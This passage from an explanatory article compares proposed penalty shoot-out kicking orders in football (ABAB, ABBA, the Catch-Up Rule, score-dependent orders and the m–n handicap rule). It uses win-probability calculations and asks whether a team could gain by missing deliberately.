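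Csató and Petróczy also found that the stronger team was no more likely to win the shoot-out. Earlier studies, mostly of national cups, had found that the stronger team was more likely to win, though its chance rarely exceeded 60%. In both cases, a weaker team has good reason to defend and hope for penalties, and changing the kicking order would not affect that.

### Alternating and catching up

Most proposed reforms change the order of kicking, which is currently ABAB. Under ABBA, the team that kicked second in one round kicks first in the next. Both orders are fixed in advance, so a team that misses deliberately gives up a goal and gains nothing.

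ABBA is the only one of these reforms that top-level football has tried. Several competitions used it in 2017 and 2018, until the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, stopped the experiments in November 2018. King's College London's *Could rule change make penalty shoot outs fairer* reports that the change was difficult to implement and confused spectators.

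Brams and Ismail (2016), in *Making the Rules of Sports Fairer*, proposed a Catch-Up Rule for shoot-outs. If one team scores in a round and the other misses, the team that missed kicks first in the next round. If both score or both miss, the order switches. They assumed that the first kicker in a round scores with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/3. The team that starts the shoot-out then wins 64% of the time under ABAB, but only 51% under the Catch-Up Rule.

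Because a miss can now change the order, a team might want to miss. The incentive is strongest for the second kicker in a round when the first has just missed. If the second kicker scores, the opponents kick first in the next round. If the second kicker misses on purpose, their own team goes first, which adds p − q to its expected goals and takes p − q from the opponents'. The kicker therefore gives up a sure goal for a gain of 2(p − q), which Brams and Ismail say cannot be worthwhile unless p − q is greater than 1/2. With their figures, that gain is a sixth of a goal.

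Their proof counts expected goals, but teams care about winning, and the two can favour different choices. A direct calculation of the chance of winning gives the same answer, however. Suppose the teams are level in the fourth round and the first kicker has missed. The second team then wins the shoot-out 88% of the time if its kicker scores and 53% of the time if the kicker misses on purpose. Losing a point can help under TRb because serving is worth much more than kicking first. A server who wins 75% of points gains 50 percentage points on the next rally by serving instead of receiving, while kicking first in a round adds about eight percentage points to the chance of scoring.

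Csató (2018), in *A comparison of penalty shootout designs in soccer*, found the Catch-Up Rule no fairer than ABBA and more complicated, though he thought an adjusted version was promising. *Fairness in penalty shootouts* (2020) concludes that if scoring probabilities stay the same throughout, kicking orders that depend on earlier kicks are no better than fixed ones.

### When kickers protect themselves

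Anbarcı, Sun and Ünver (2021), in *Designing Practical and Fair Sequential Team Contests*, reach a different conclusion because the kickers in their model choose how much risk to take. Each kicker wants the team to win but also wants to look good, and missing the goal is more embarrassing than having a shot saved. Kickers therefore aim further inside the goal than is best for the team, though they aim closer to the best spot when a goal would help the team more.

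Some evidence supports this. In a study of 536 penalties in UEFA competitions, players scored with 77% of shots aimed at the lower corners and 86% of those aimed at the upper ones, yet they aimed low four times as often. The players who shot high may have been better at it, so the gap probably overstates how much the others would have gained by aiming high. Still, cautious shooting is a form of underperformance that isn't caused by tournament rules.

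Anbarcı and colleagues call an order fair if equally good teams have equal chances of winning whenever the score is level at the start of a round. If the score is level going into the last regular round and sudden death would be even, a goal by the second kicker raises that team's chance of winning by 1/2, either from 1/2 to 1 if the first kicker missed or from 0 to 1/2 if the first kicker scored. A goal by the first kicker is also worth exactly 1/2, so both kickers take the same risks and kicking first doesn't matter.

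When one team is ahead, the risks kickers take depend on which team kicks first. The order is therefore fair in the regular rounds only if a team that leads 1–0 has the same chance of kicking first in the next round as its opponents would have if they led. ABAB and ABBA both fail this test. Under ABBA, the team that started the shoot-out always kicks second in the second round, whether it is ahead or behind. Among orders that ignore the score, only a new coin toss before every round passes. ABBA is fair in sudden death, where the score is always level at the start of a round.

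ABAB is not fair in sudden death either, because the model has several equilibria. In some the first team wins more often, in others the second team does, and in one both are equally likely to win. This could explain why studies of different competitions disagree, but a theory compatible with all those findings is also hard to test.

The practical orders that Anbarcı and colleagues favour let the team that is behind kick first. Durham University's *Penalty shootouts could be fairer* (2021) describes their "score-dependent alternate order", which they found fair in both the regular rounds and sudden death. If the teams take turns kicking first when the score is level, this order is TRa applied to penalties. Under this order, a team could miss on purpose to stay behind and keep kicking first. With the probabilities that Brams and Ismail used, kicking first instead of second is worth a sixth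 of a goal per round. Even over four more rounds, this comes to two-thirds of a goal, less than the goal the team gave up by missing.

### A lower target for the second team

Brams, Ismail and Kilgour later proposed keeping the usual kicking order and handicapping the team that kicks first. Under their m–n rule, with m = 5 and n = 4, the first team wins if it reaches five goals before the second reaches four. If both reach their targets in the same round, the shoot-out goes to sudden death. Brams and his colleagues expect a shoot-out to last about six rounds. A miss can't change the order or the targets, so it never helps the team that misses.

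The rule is easy to follow, which helps because IFAB's technical director, David Elleray, has stressed that simple changes are more likely to be adopted. But the handicap is too large. It makes the teams equal when the first kicker scores 75% of the time and the second 60%. With those probabilities, the first team would win about 73% of shoot-outs under the present rule, a higher share than any of the studies above found.

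The table compares how the team that starts the shoot-out does under each rule. Brams and Ismail calculated the first figures for ABAB and the Catch-Up Rule, and the others follow from the same model.

| Rule | Chance of winning if p = 3/4 and q = 2/3 | Chance if both are 3/4 | Can a miss change the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 64% | 50% | No |
| ABBA | 52% | 50% | No |
| Catch-Up Rule | 51% | 50% | Yes, but the miss costs more than it gains |
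| Team behind kicks first, otherwise alternating | 51% | 50% | Yes, but the miss costs more than it gains |
| m–n rule with 5 and 4 | 38% | 24% | No |

If kicking first is no advantage, as the largest samples suggest, the team kicking second would win about three-quarters of shoot-outs under the m–n rule. Teams that won the toss would then choose to kick second, and the toss would matter far more than it does now. Brams and colleagues acknowledge that other targets might work better and would need testing. ABBA does not risk giving one team such a large advantage, because in this model it is exactly fair when kicking first makes no difference and nearly fair when it does.
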